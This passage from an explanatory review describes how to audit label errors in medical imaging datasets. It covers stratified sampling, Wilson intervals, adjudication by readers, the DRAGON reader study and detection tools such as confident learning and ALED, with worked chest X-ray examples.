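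The largest benefit was on breast MRI scans with outlines drawn by software, where a method called IOP-FL scored 69.3, compared with 63.1 for ordinary training. This suggests that tolerant methods can help with errors that are not random. Bujotzek and colleagues turned their results into a guide that recommends different methods for misplaced edges, missing objects and confused classes. To use the guide, a team has to know which of these errors its labels contain, so it would need to check some of the labels first.

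### What an algorithm cannot learn from the labels

Two hospitals could have identical X-rays and identical labels even if the labels were correct at only one of them. At the first, 10% of patients have an enlarged heart, and the labels are correct. At the second, 20% have one, but radiologists left out every mild case. An algorithm that receives only the X-rays and labels must produce the same model for both hospitals. That model would be right at the first and miss half the enlarged hearts at the second. Telling the two hospitals apart requires information from outside the labels, such as a second reading of some images.

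Every method that claims to correct systematic errors has to get this information from somewhere. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) proposes an algorithm for correcting distorted outlines with a small set of carefully checked ones. It argues that correcting such a bias without any reference is almost impossible. Wei and colleagues found that relabelling, reweighting and other approaches that first try to detect wrong labels typically require clean data.

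Sometimes the outside information is an assumption. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) addresses outlines that are worse for one group of patients than for another. Its method trains a network to outline every patient in the style of a reference group, without any verified outlines. It works if the reference group has the better outlines. Software can choose the group with the lowest loss early in training, but Parikh and colleagues warn that the loss may be low only because that group's images are easier.

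Training that tolerates wrong labels also leaves errors in the test set, where they can raise or lower a model's score. The evidence for its robustness depends on good test labels. Rolnick and colleagues used a clean test set, and the benchmarks scored models against expert or consensus labels wherever these existed. A team without such labels could apply the same methods but couldn't reliably tell whether they had worked.

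### When the training labels can go unchecked

Skipping an audit of the training labels is defensible if the test labels come from an independent and better reference standard, and the test set has enough cases of each finding and patient group that matters. A developer might train on 200,000 labels derived from reports and test on several thousand X-rays with CT confirmation. If the model does well enough on that test for its intended use, the faults in the training labels no longer matter much. For the same reason, a team that can check only a few hundred labels should check the test set first.

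The argument fails if one program or one group of annotators labelled both the training and test sets, because the model can then score well by repeating their mistakes. It is also weaker if the team plans to publish its dataset, since other researchers may build a test set from labels meant only for training. If a model does badly on a sound test set, even a modest check of the training labels would help its developers decide whether those labels caused the problem. The check would also supply the error rates that loss correction and co-teaching need.

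## How is a label audit carried out?

A label audit starts with a definition of what the label should record and ends with recomputed results and a record of every change. In an invented example, a team wants to test a model on 100,000 chest X-rays. Software has used the radiologists' reports to label 5,000 of them (5%) "enlarged heart". Readers check 200 of the positive labels and find 30 wrong, then check 200 of the negative labels and find 4 wrong. The team can then estimate that only 2.65% of all the labels are wrong, but that the software correctly labelled only about 69% of the enlarged hearts.

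### Defining the label

Auditors need to know what a label should record before they can call it wrong. "Enlarged heart" could mean a heart more than half as wide as the chest, a heart that most radiologists would call large, or heart disease confirmed by ultrasound. The heart also looks larger on X-rays from portable bedside machines, so the definition has to cover those. If the team chooses a heart more than half as wide as the chest on a standard front view, whether or not the report mentions it, the readers need the images but not the reports.

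Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, describe a case in which graders applied different definitions. Three retina specialists graded photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) and macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina). Swelling is hard to judge on a flat photograph, so they looked for fatty deposits near the centre. The protocol counted deposits within one disc diameter, the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye, but some of the specialists had been counting deposits within two. They discovered the difference only when they met to discuss their answers, and the researchers dropped the specialists' independent oedema readings from the later analyses. The labels on the images used to tune the model still followed the two-diameter rule, while those on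 the final test images followed the one-diameter rule, so an auditor would need a different rule for each set.

### Checking the instructions

The auditor also needs to read the instructions the original annotators followed, and usually has to write better ones for the new readers. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues tested how much the wording and pictures in instructions matter in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022). They recruited 156 professional annotators from four companies and 708 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to outline instruments in images of surgery. Each annotator worked from a short text, a longer text with counter-examples and unusual cases, or the longer text with pictures. The experiment covered 14,040 annotated images.

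The longer text barely changed the number of severe errors, meaning outlines that did not overlap the correct one at all (median change +0.4% across the five groups of annotators). Adding pictures reduced severe errors by a median of 33.9%, and every group improved. With the illustrated instructions, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with the short text (95% credible interval 0.28 to 0.50). The pictures did not significantly improve the outline once annotators had found an instrument, so most of the benefit came from finding the right object. Professionals' odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of crowdworkers.

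Anyone can learn to recognise a surgical instrument, so the effect may not be the same size for radiologists judging borderline hearts. No one in the experiment received the short text with pictures, so the longer text may also have helped once the pictures made it easier to follow. Pictures are easy to add, though, and the team with the chest X-rays could include a few borderline hearts, a bedside image and a patient with a curved spine, each with the correct answer.

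Checking annotations a second time does not make up for poor instructions. *Quality Assured* (2024) examined the internal quality checks of four annotation companies. Even when the checkers had the longer or illustrated instructions, the median overlap with the correct outlines did not change at two companies and rose by less than 2% at the other two. Annotators with illustrated instructions did much better than annotators with poorer instructions whose work was then checked. An auditor who gives new readers the same vague instructions may get the same mistakes again.

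### Drawing the sample

If the team drew 400 X-rays at random from all 100,000, only about 20 would have a positive label. That is too few to judge the positive labels, so the team samples separately from the positives and the negatives, groups that statisticians call strata. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* discusses the same problem for diagnoses that software assigns from hospital records. In its example, a disease affects 2% of patients, so a random sample of 500 would contain about ten people with the disease. If the software had found nine of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 60% to nearly 100%. The paper suggests sampling equal numbers of patients with and without the recorded diagnosis.

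Most of the visible mistakes are among the positive labels, but an audit that checks only those cannot reliably measure how many cases the labels miss. For *Characterizing the Clinical and Genetic Spectrum of Polycystic Ovary Syndrome*, reviewers read 50 charts from each of four groups of women whom different search rules had identified as having this hormonal disorder. A strict rule based on diagnosis codes found 8,340 women, and reviewers confirmed the diagnosis in 98% of the charts they read. A broad rule found 41,205 women, with 30% confirmed. These rates imply about 12,400 women with the disorder in the broad group and about 8,200 in the strict group, so the strict rule's label sensitivity, the share of women with the disorder whom it found, would be 66% at best. With only 50 charts, the true rate in the broad group could be anything from 19% to 44%, which makes this ceiling very rough.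 It also leaves out women whom all four rules missed, and estimating their number would require a sample of unflagged women.

The team should also sample separately from any patient group it wants a result for, such as women and men, or patients over 80. It must choose cases at random within each stratum, but the strata can be based on almost anything known in advance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) divides a model's answers by how confident the model was. Its estimates remain valid even if that confidence is misleading, because the sampling within each stratum is random and the calculation weights each stratum by its size.

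An audit works best when it samples patients and then takes one X-ray from each. The labels on two X-rays of the same patient probably share the same mistake, so the second adds little information. In the ultrasound study by Ervik and colleagues, specialists labeled 3,131 images from only seven patients. An error rate from such a sample is precise for those seven patients but a poor estimate for other people.

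### Reading the cases again

The readers should see neither the old label nor the model's answer. A reader who is unsure about a borderline heart may accept the existing label, so a check in which readers can see it, such as the one by Rafferty and Rajan, probably makes labels look more accurate than a blind reading would. Their agree-or-disagree format also did not record uncertainty, and they recommend a confidence scale for future checks. Seeing a written report can also sway readers, as may have happened in the audit by Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues.

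Blinding is common in studies of retinal software. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, graders saw neither the software's output nor one another's grades. An audit also needs to mix positives and negatives in random order, because a reader who gets 200 positively labelled X-rays in a row will soon guess the labels. About half of the 400 X-rays in the example have a positive label, compared with 5% in the dataset, and a reader who notices this may start calling more hearts large even if the order is random. The instructions should therefore tie the answer to a measurement wherever possible.

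Specialist qualifications help less than one might expect. In Krause and colleagues' study, three retina specialists each found between 74% and 82% of the photographs that a final consensus graded as at least moderate retinopathy, while three general ophthalmologists found 75% to 76%. Any one of these readers would have been a weak standard for an audit, which is a good reason to use two or three per case. Practicing together also helps readers agree. Ervik and colleagues' three specialists reviewed 391 example images as a group before working independently, although all 391 came from a single patient.

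### Settling disagreements

With three readers, the simplest form of adjudication is a majority vote. Krause and colleagues compared it with discussion. Three specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed every photograph on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus. They agreed that 210 photographs showed at least moderate retinopathy. A majority vote on their original grades would have identified 185 of these (88.1%), and the other 25 were identified only after discussion. Across all the photographs, discussion gave 97 a higher grade than the majority vote and 16 a lower one.

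The pattern makes sense because many signs of the disease are tiny. A microaneurysm is a small bulge in a blood vessel, and if only one of three readers spots it, the other two outvote that reader. In a discussion, the reader who saw it can point it out. Krause and colleagues also compared the consensus with a majority vote of the three general ophthalmologists and had a specialist explain the 193 differences. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 69, and confusion over image artefacts, such as dust on the lens, for 39. The specialists also found gaps in the official grades, such as between moderate and severe disease when there are many haemorrhages, and agreed on more precise definitions as they worked.

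This is good evidence that discussion and voting give different answers, but weaker evidence that discussion gives the right one. The same three specialists produced both sets of answers, and no independent test confirmed the 25 extra cases. Discussion can also lead to a wrong answer when one confident person persuades the others, and it gave inconsistent results in the Hungarian knee study.

A senior arbiter settles disagreements faster than a meeting does. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, two graders assessed each eye independently and a senior ophthalmologist settled their differences. This method leaves disputed cases to one person's judgement. Krause and colleagues didn't test it, but their individual specialists each missed at least 18% of the moderate or worse disease, so seniority alone is weak evidence that an arbiter is right.

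None of these methods corrects an error that all the readers share, because the case never reaches adjudication. For images that had not gone to adjudication, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* accepted any grade on which the human grader and the algorithm agreed, so it counted both as correct if both missed the disease. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labels for online shopping, measured how much such errors can matter. A panel of language models accepted 88.9% of its software-generated labels, and treating all of those as correct gave an accuracy of 92.6%. When experts first checked 400 of the accepted labels, they found 12 wrong, which lowered the estimate to 90.5%. An audit can guard against this by sending a random sample of the agreed cases to adjudication along with the disputed ones.

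An external test, such as a biopsy or a different kind of scan, can reveal errors that every reader makes. Krause and colleagues wanted one for macular oedema, which generally requires a cross-sectional scan of the retina or stereoscopic photographs. But doctors don't order tests at random. They biopsy suspicious lumps and leave the others alone, so a biopsy can show which positive labels are wrong but is little help in checking the negative ones. In the example, patients with a heart ultrasound on file probably had symptoms of heart disease. The team could use those scans to check its panel of readers, but couldn't treat those patients' X-rays as a random sample of the 100,000.

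### Estimating the error rates

Since the team drew equal numbers of positives and negatives, it has to weight the results by the size of each group.

| Label | X-rays in dataset | Checked | Wrong | Estimated wrong in dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 5,000 | 200 | 30 (15%) | 750 |
| Negative | 95,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 1,900 |

If $W_k$ is the share of the dataset in stratum $k$ and $e_k$ is the error rate found there, the overall error rate is

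$$e = \sum_k W_k\,e_k = 0.05 \times 0.15 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.0265$$

Without the weights, the team would get 34 errors in 400, or 8.5%, which is more than three times too high.

An error rate of 2.65% sounds excellent, but most of the errors are missed disease. The labels correctly identify 4,250 enlarged hearts and miss about 1,900, so

$$\text{label sensitivity} = \frac{4{,}250}{4{,}250 + 1{,}900} \approx 69\%$$

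Label specificity is 93,100 / 93,850, or about 99%. Weighting matters even more for sensitivity than for the error rate. The readers found 174 enlarged hearts in the sample, of which 170 had a positive label, so an analyst who ignored the weights would wrongly report a label sensitivity of 98%.

A small error rate among negatives lowers label sensitivity this much only when negatives greatly outnumber positives. *A strategy for validation of variables* tested software that sorted US veterans' colonoscopies into 825,413 normal and 1,013,630 abnormal. With normal as the positive class, 3% of the negative labels were wrong, a higher share than in the X-ray example. Label sensitivity was still 96% because the two classes were similar in size.

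### Putting an interval on the estimate

The estimate of 69% depends on four X-rays. If the sample had included two or eight missed hearts instead of four, the estimate would have been very different, so the team needs a confidence interval.

The formula in most introductory textbooks takes the observed share and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For 4 errors in 200, it gives 0.1% to 3.9%. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, strongly advise against it, because it performs badly when the share is close to zero, as label error rates usually are. The Wilson interval is a better choice. For an observed share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it runs between

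$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the negatives, this gives an interval of 0.8% to 5.0%. Klie and colleagues prefer an "exact" interval, which is slightly wider, at about 0.5% to 5.0%. If the true error rate is 0.8%, the labels miss about 740 enlarged hearts and their sensitivity is 85%. If it is 5.0%, they miss about 4,780 and their sensitivity is 47%. The audit so far can't distinguish fairly good labels from labels that miss more than half of the enlarged hearts.

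The positives contribute very little to this uncertainty. Their interval of 10.7% to 20.6% by itself moves label sensitivity only between 68% and 70%. They also contribute little to the uncertainty in the overall error rate, which could be anything from about 0.8% to 4.5%. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance of a stratified estimate as the sum of each stratum's variance multiplied by $W_k^2$, and the negatives supply 98% of that sum here.

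So the readers have to check more negatives. The table assumes that 2% of them continue to be wrong.

| Negatives checked | Wrong | Interval for share wrong | Resulting label sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 0.8% to 5.0% | 47% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.3% to 3.1% | 59% to 78% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 1.5% to 2.7% | 62% to 75% |

Results for separate groups of patients need even larger samples. Suppose women account for half of the positive labels and half of the negative ones, and the positives are equally reliable in both sexes. The readers check 1,000 negatives from each sex and find 26 wrong in women and 14 in men. The estimated label sensitivity is 63% for women and 76% for men, a gap that would worry anyone studying fairness, but 2,000 readings are too few to establish that the difference is real. The intervals are 54% to 72% for women and 66% to 84% for men, and if the labels were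 equally good, a difference at least this large would still turn up by chance about one time in twenty.

Many published checks use small samples. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) collected 80 error rates reported for datasets, 64 of them from checking only a sample. The median sample size was 200 and the median error rate was 6%. An error rate of 6% in a sample of 200 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 10%.

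### When the readers find no errors

Even if the readers had found no errors in the 200 negatives, the true error rate could still be above zero. If a share $p$ of the negatives is wrong, the chance of drawing $n$ correct ones in a row is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so with 95% confidence the error rate is no higher than that, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

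For 200 negatives, the limit is 1.5%, or 1,425 missed cases in the dataset. Label sensitivity could then be as low as 75%, even though the readers found no missed cases in the sample. To be confident that sensitivity was at least 95%, the team would need to check about 1,270 negatives without finding an error.

### Spending the readings well

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) applies an old result from survey statistics to label audits. For a fixed number of readings, sampling each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of errors within it, $N_k\sqrt{e_k(1-e_k)}$, gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. In the example, this product is about 1,785 for the positives and 13,300 for the negatives. Of 400 readings, 47 should therefore go to positives and 353 to negatives, which would reduce the margin of error from 1.9 to 1.5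 percentage points. The best split for estimating label sensitivity has even fewer positives. Because the team doesn't know the error rates at the start, it makes sense to begin with an even split and adjust it after the first few hundred readings.

If the team recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every batch and stops when it likes the result, the interval will miss the true error rate more than 5% of the time. Lin and colleagues construct intervals that remain valid whenever the audit stops. They tested the method on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya with expert-verified species labels. Estimating the error rate to within two percentage points took a median of 603 checks, compared with 4,154 for a standard fixed-sample guarantee. A simpler approximate formula needed 1,481 checks on these records but fewer than the new method on two other datasets, although it was given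 the true spread of the errors in advance.

Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection, for teams that receive labels in batches. The team chooses an error rate that it would accept and one that it would reject, then checks labels until it can accept or reject the batch. With 24,799 film reviews and rates of 2% and 5%, the version that needed the fewest checks took 155 on average. Estimating the error rate to within two percentage points would take between 260 and 501. Acceptance sampling is useful for deciding whether to send a batch back to an annotation company, but it can't replace an audit because it doesn't estimate the error rate precisely. It would also often accept the X-ray labels in the example, since their overall error rate is only 2.65%.

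### Keeping indeterminate cases visible

Some X-rays will be indeterminate, perhaps because the patient breathed out or the edge of the heart is hidden. Many studies remove such cases. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* used a majority vote of three graders and discarded every eye on which all three disagreed. The nationwide screening study that accepted agreed grades also excluded images that either the grader or the algorithm found ungradable. Removing the hardest cases makes both the labels and the model look better than they would in a clinic, where doctors still have to decide how to care for these patients.

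It is better to give readers an explicit option for such cases, as Ervik and colleagues did with "not interpretable", and to report how often they used it. The *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* study kept "ungradable" as one of its three possible outcomes. An audit can then calculate its results twice, counting the unclear cases first as normal and then as enlarged. Suppose that, besides the 4 missed enlarged hearts among the 200 negatives, the readers can't place another 6. If all 6 are normal, label sensitivity remains 69%. If all 6 are enlarged, 5% of the negatives are wrong and label sensitivity falls to 47%. A sharper definition or an ultrasound scan might narrow this range, but reading more X-rays won't, because the uncertainty comes from the images, not the sample size.

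### Recomputing the study's results

Because the model and the labels may be wrong on the same cases, the team also has to run the model on the audited X-rays. Suppose it flags 153 of the 170 correct positives (90%) and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Measured against the original labels, its sensitivity is 162 out of 200, or 81%. In the larger sample of 2,000 negatives, the readers found 40 missed hearts, and the model flags 10 of them (25%). In the whole dataset, it would then detect about

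$$0.90 \times 4{,}250 + 0.25 \times 1{,}900 = 4{,}300$$

of the 6,150 enlarged hearts, which gives a true sensitivity of 70%. If the team had assumed that the model's errors were independent of the label errors, it would have arrived at 90%. The corrected figure is uncertain too, since it relies on 40 missed hearts. That source alone allows anything from 67% to 75%.

Better labels can also change a developer's view of which improvements matter. Krause and colleagues improved an earlier model first with sharper images and then with other changes, including more training data. Measured against the majority vote, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.978 with sharper images and to 0.986 with the other changes, so the images seemed to account for most of the gain. Measured against the consensus after discussion, it rose from 0.942 to 0.960 and then to 0.986, so the other changes contributed more.

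Recomputing a result may require auditors to record the correct label for each wrong one, as Lin and colleagues do, because some errors affect the result more than others. In the Kenyan wildlife data, payments to landowners depend on the diversity of species, and correcting the labels reduced the diversity score from 8.16 to 4.94. Mistaking a cow for a lion adds a rare species, whereas confusing two common antelopes hardly changes the score. In medicine, labelling a tumour as a harmless cyst has very different consequences from labelling a cyst as a tumour.

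### Auditing outlines and scores

An outline is rarely completely right or wrong, so researchers usually compare two outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the volume they share divided by the sum of their volumes. The score depends heavily on the size of the object. If an annotator draws the edge of a spherical tumour 1 mm too far out all round, the Dice score is 0.73 for a tumour 10 mm across and 0.94 for one 50 mm across. For a patient with both tumours, an annotator who outlined the large one perfectly and missed the small one would score 0.996.

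An audit of outlines should start by counting objects, and report how many the annotators missed, how many they outlined that aren't there, and how many they put in the wrong class. For objects that both the original annotator and the auditor outlined, the distance between the edges is often more informative than the overlap. It also helps to have two readers outline the same cases independently, since the original outlines can't be expected to match one reader more closely than a second reader does.

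Video adds further problems. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, drew on 92 experts to list common mistakes in testing software for surgical video. For example, the reference labels may give one instrument different identity numbers in different frames. Measures calculated on single frames won't reveal this error, and measures of tracking over time will penalise a model that correctly keeps the same number. An average over all frames can also hide poor outlines in the most difficult part of an operation. An auditor should check whole stretches of video and sample separately from the phases that matter most.

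For grades, an audit should report errors at the threshold where treatment changes, as well as a summary of agreement that accounts for the size of disagreements. In Krause and colleagues' study, the majority vote differed from the consensus by two steps on only 27 photographs and never by more. The weighted kappa was 0.91, which looks nearly perfect, but the vote had missed 12% of the moderate or worse disease. For measurements in millimetres or millilitres, the auditor can report the average difference between the old and new values and how widely the differences vary. A consistent error of 1 mm in heart wall thickness would be harmless in most patients but would change the diagnosis in those close to the 15 mm limit.

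### Recording every change

For each audited case, the team should keep the original label, every reader's independent answer, the adjudicated answer and the reason for any change. It should also note which version of the instructions the readers used. When software produces the labels, Rafferty and Rajan want dataset publishers to name the program, its version, its rules and how it handles uncertain findings.

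The original dataset should remain available alongside the corrected one, since other researchers may have published results on it. *GLI-AL* (2026), a collection of outlines on brain scans, froze its files before release and listed the size and a digital fingerprint of each, so users can check whether they have the same version. All 1,251 cases passed this check, which confirms that the files are unaltered but not that the outlines are right.

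Correcting the audited cases leaves errors in the rest of the dataset. In the example, the first 400 readings fix only 34 of an estimated 2,650 wrong labels. *LongBanana* (2026), a benchmark for image-generating programs, audited a random sample of 5,604 of its 46,700 labels, found an error rate of 3.34%, and reviewed labels related to each error. The team changed 1.3% of all the labels, and the programs' scores moved by less than one percentage point. But at an error rate of 3.34%, the full set would contain about 1,560 wrong labels, and the team changed only about 600. If the sample was representative, more than half of the errors remain, which makes the small change in scores less reassuring.

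### The DRAGON reader study

Bosma, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The DRAGON benchmark for clinical NLP*, carried out a modest audit of a medical dataset. DRAGON tests how well language software extracts information from Dutch medical reports. It contains 28,824 reports from five hospitals. Its 28 tasks include finding the size of a tumour and deciding whether a report mentions a lung nodule. Trained investigators had labelled most of the reports under the supervision of clinicians, but nobody had measured how well the investigators agreed with each other.

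The researchers grouped similar tasks into 16 blocks and randomly drew 30 to 50 reports for each, 550 in total, or about 2% of all reports. Two readers then labeled each sampled report independently. None of the readers had worked on the same task before, so each report had three independent answers, including the original.

For most tasks, the readers matched the original labels at least 90% of the time. Agreement among the three answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic related to kappa), averaged 0.859 across the 24 tasks that involved classes or measurements. Alpha was much lower for three tasks: 0.333 for identifying where a cancer had started, 0.550 for judging whether one medical sentence follows from another, and 0.557 for extracting grades of hip osteoarthritis.

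Bosma and colleagues attribute the low figures mainly to the new readers, who had less training than the original annotators and could not consult clinicians. The hip task offers some support for this. The best program agreed with the original labels better than the readers did, with an alpha of about 0.70, which would be hard to achieve if those labels were erratic. But a program can also learn a consistent mistake, and the explanation is less certain for the other two tasks, on which the best program performed poorly.

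The readers' weaker training also means they were not a better reference standard than the labels they were checking. When a reader and a label differed, either could be wrong, and the study did not adjudicate these cases. With 30 to 50 reports per block, a match rate of 90% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 75% to 96%. The readers also worked only from the reports, so they could not detect findings that the original doctors had missed. Bosma and colleagues plan to re-examine reports where the best programs disagree with the labels. This should find many errors efficiently, but it will miss errors that the programs and labels share.

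Even so, 550 reports were enough to identify three tasks whose labels need a closer look, in a benchmark that previously had no figures on agreement. The researchers could turn this into a full audit by asking clinicians to settle the disputed reports and then recomputing the programs' scores.

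## Can software and AI models find the wrong labels?

Software can find many wrong labels with much less work than a full review, but it also flags correct labels on difficult cases and misses errors that follow a pattern. Most methods look for errors where a model and the labels disagree, as in Bosma and colleagues' plan for the DRAGON reports.

### Confident learning

The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) described in *Confident Learning* and released as free software called Cleanlab. It needs only the recorded labels and a model's predictions. Suppose a team has 500 chest X-rays labelled "enlarged heart" and 9,500 labelled "normal".

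The team first splits the X-rays into four groups, trains a model on three of them and runs it on the fourth. It repeats this until every X-ray has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. A model that had trained on an X-ray might have memorised its label. For the same reason, all X-rays of one patient should go into the same group.

The program then sets a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the model gives that class among cases with that label:

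$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{k:\,\text{label}_k=j}\hat p_{k,j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of cases labelled $j$, and $\hat p_{k,j}$ is the model's probability that case $k$ belongs to class $j$. Suppose the thresholds are 0.40 for "enlarged" and 0.95 for "normal". A rare class often has a low threshold, like the one for "enlarged".

A model might give an X-ray labelled normal a probability of 0.45 for an enlarged heart and 0.55 for a normal one. A simple comparison would not flag this X-ray, because the more probable class matches the label. Confident learning instead uses the model's average probability for each class, among X-rays with that label, as a threshold. Here 0.45 is above the threshold for enlarged and 0.55 is far below the one for normal, so the X-ray is counted as "labelled normal, probably enlarged". If a case passes both thresholds, it goes to the class with the higher probability,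 and if it passes neither, the program leaves it out of the count.

The counts form a table of recorded labels against likely ones.

| Label | Probably enlarged | Probably normal | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged (500) | 320 | 80 | 100 |
| Normal (9,500) | 160 | 7,840 | 1,500 |

The program scales each row up to the full number of labels. Of the counted X-rays labelled enlarged, 20% are probably normal, which scales up to 100 of all 500. Of those labelled normal, 2% are probably enlarged, which scales up to 190 of all 9,500. The program therefore estimates 290 wrong labels and a label sensitivity of 400 / 590, or 68%.

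Finally, the program ranks the suspect labels by margin, lowest first. The margin is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other label. The X-ray above has a margin of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. An X-ray labelled normal with a probability of 0.95 for an enlarged heart has a margin of 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90, so it goes near the top of the list, where reviewers start.

The table resembles the result of an audit, but nobody looked at the X-rays to produce it. Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the model's probabilities are not too far off and the noise depends only on the true class. In medicine, the noise often depends on the individual case as well. A model trained on labels that omit faint lesions learns to give them a low probability, so those errors no longer stand out.

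### Losses, neighbours and clusters

A simpler method ranks cases by loss, the penalty used in training. With two classes, this gives the same order as the margin, because both depend only on the probability of the recorded label. In practice, the two methods differ in where they cut off the list. *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* trained several networks together on frames from operations, then took the 24,997 frames with the highest error as candidates for manual correction. Losses are less informative when the networks have already trained on the same frames, because a memorised wrong label has a low loss.

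Nearest-neighbour methods compare each image's label with the labels of similar images. They find similar images using the long list of numbers that a network produces for each image just before its final answer, since similar images usually have similar lists. If nine of the ten images closest to an X-ray labelled "normal" are labelled "pneumonia", the "normal" label is suspect. Cleanlab has a version of confident learning that uses these neighbours instead of the network's final predictions.

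Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, also work with the lists of numbers, on the argument that the network's last layer is the most likely to fit wrong labels. Their method, ALED, first compresses each list to a few numbers. One measures the image's position along the line between the averages of the two classes, and the others come from random directions. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, using a procedure that resists outliers so that a few wrong labels have little influence. For an image at position $z$, it compares how well the two distributions fit:

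$$\Lambda = \frac{f_{\text{other label}}(z)}{f_{\text{recorded label}}(z)}$$

By default, ALED averages the fits over ten sets of random directions and flags the label if the ratio exceeds 2.

The Bayesian part converts the ratio into a probability using how common each class is. Suppose 10% of X-rays have the label "pneumonia", and one labelled "normal" has a ratio of 6. The odds of pneumonia are 6 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.67, which is a probability of 40%. ALED's default rule would flag this X-ray even though "normal" is still more likely, so many of its flags may be false when a disease is rare.

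Chaudhry and colleagues tested the method by flipping 5% of the labels at random in four small sets of medical images. They used a DenseNet121 network already trained on everyday photographs. The table shows the share of flipped labels that each method found and, in brackets, the share of its flags that were correct.

| Method | Chest X-rays | Breast ultrasound | Retinal photographs | Blood cells |
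|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 42% (94%) | 0% | 14% (26%) | 29% (100%) |
| The same, with neighbours | 53% (80%) | 3% (13%) | 23% (32%) | 38% (92%) |
| ALED | 85% (84%) | 7% (29%) | 47% (32%) | 91% (96%) |

ALED found far more errors, but the differences partly reflect the programs' cut-offs for flagging an image. Confident learning often ranked the images about as well as ALED but used a stricter cut-off, so a team that read further down its list would find more errors. The results also depended on the network. When the DenseNet was trained from scratch, confident learning found 67% of the errors in the chest X-rays, and ALED's advantage shrank. Each figure is an average of only three runs, with standard errors of up to 14 percentage points. All the methods nearly failed on the breast images, perhaps because there were only 546 to train on. Randomly flipped labels are also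 easier to find than the patterned errors in reports and billing codes.

With 10% of the chest X-ray labels flipped, the network made 33.8% fewer errors on a clean test set after ALED was used to remove suspect examples from the training data, compared with 6.2% fewer after ordinary confident learning.

In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find errors in outlines and boxes by putting deliberate mistakes into the annotations. They deleted some objects, gave others the wrong class and added outlines where there was nothing. The network received the image, the altered annotations and another model's prediction, and learned to mark the changes. It helped them find 459 real errors in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The approach assumes that the original annotations are mostly right and that real mistakes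 resemble the invented ones. A shifted tumour edge, for example, is not one of the three kinds of mistake the network was trained on.

A ranked list still leaves the question of how to use the annotators' time. Bernhardt and colleagues addressed this in 2022 in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*. Their procedure allocates a fixed number of extra labels, one case at a time, to get as many correct majority labels as possible. An ambiguous image can need several labels before one answer has a majority, so the ranking favours cases that look both mislabelled and easy, and leaves the hardest images until last.

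### Why flags give no error rate

Suppose software flags 500 of 10,000 labels, and experts find that 300 of the 500 are wrong. The dataset's error rate also depends on the other 9,500 labels. If a random check of those finds 2% wrong, they contain about 190 errors, so the total is

$$300 + 0.02 \times 9{,}500 = 490$$

or 4.9%. The software found 61% of the errors, which the team could not have known without the random check.

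Since the experts read every flagged case, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged ones. If the 2% came from 4 errors in 200 labels, the total could be from about 370 to 780. With 20 errors in 1,000 labels, the range narrows to roughly 420 to 590.

Software can miss most of the wrong labels in a dataset. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely errors in ten standard datasets of images, text and sound. They checked flagged cases by having five online workers judge each one. In ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, the program flagged 5,440 of 50,000 test images, and the workers confirmed errors in 2,916, or 5.8% of the test set. Experts later reviewed a sample that included 1,000 unflagged images and found problems with 16% of those. Because unflagged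 images made up 89% of the test set, this added about 14 percentage points to the estimated error rate, bringing it to about 20%.

Much of that increase depends on what counts as an error. More than half of the problems among the unflagged images were photographs that fitted two labels, such as those showing two objects. Only 3.2% of the roughly 44,600 unflagged images had a clearly better label, but that still means the software missed about 1,400 errors.

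### Hard cases and deleted cases

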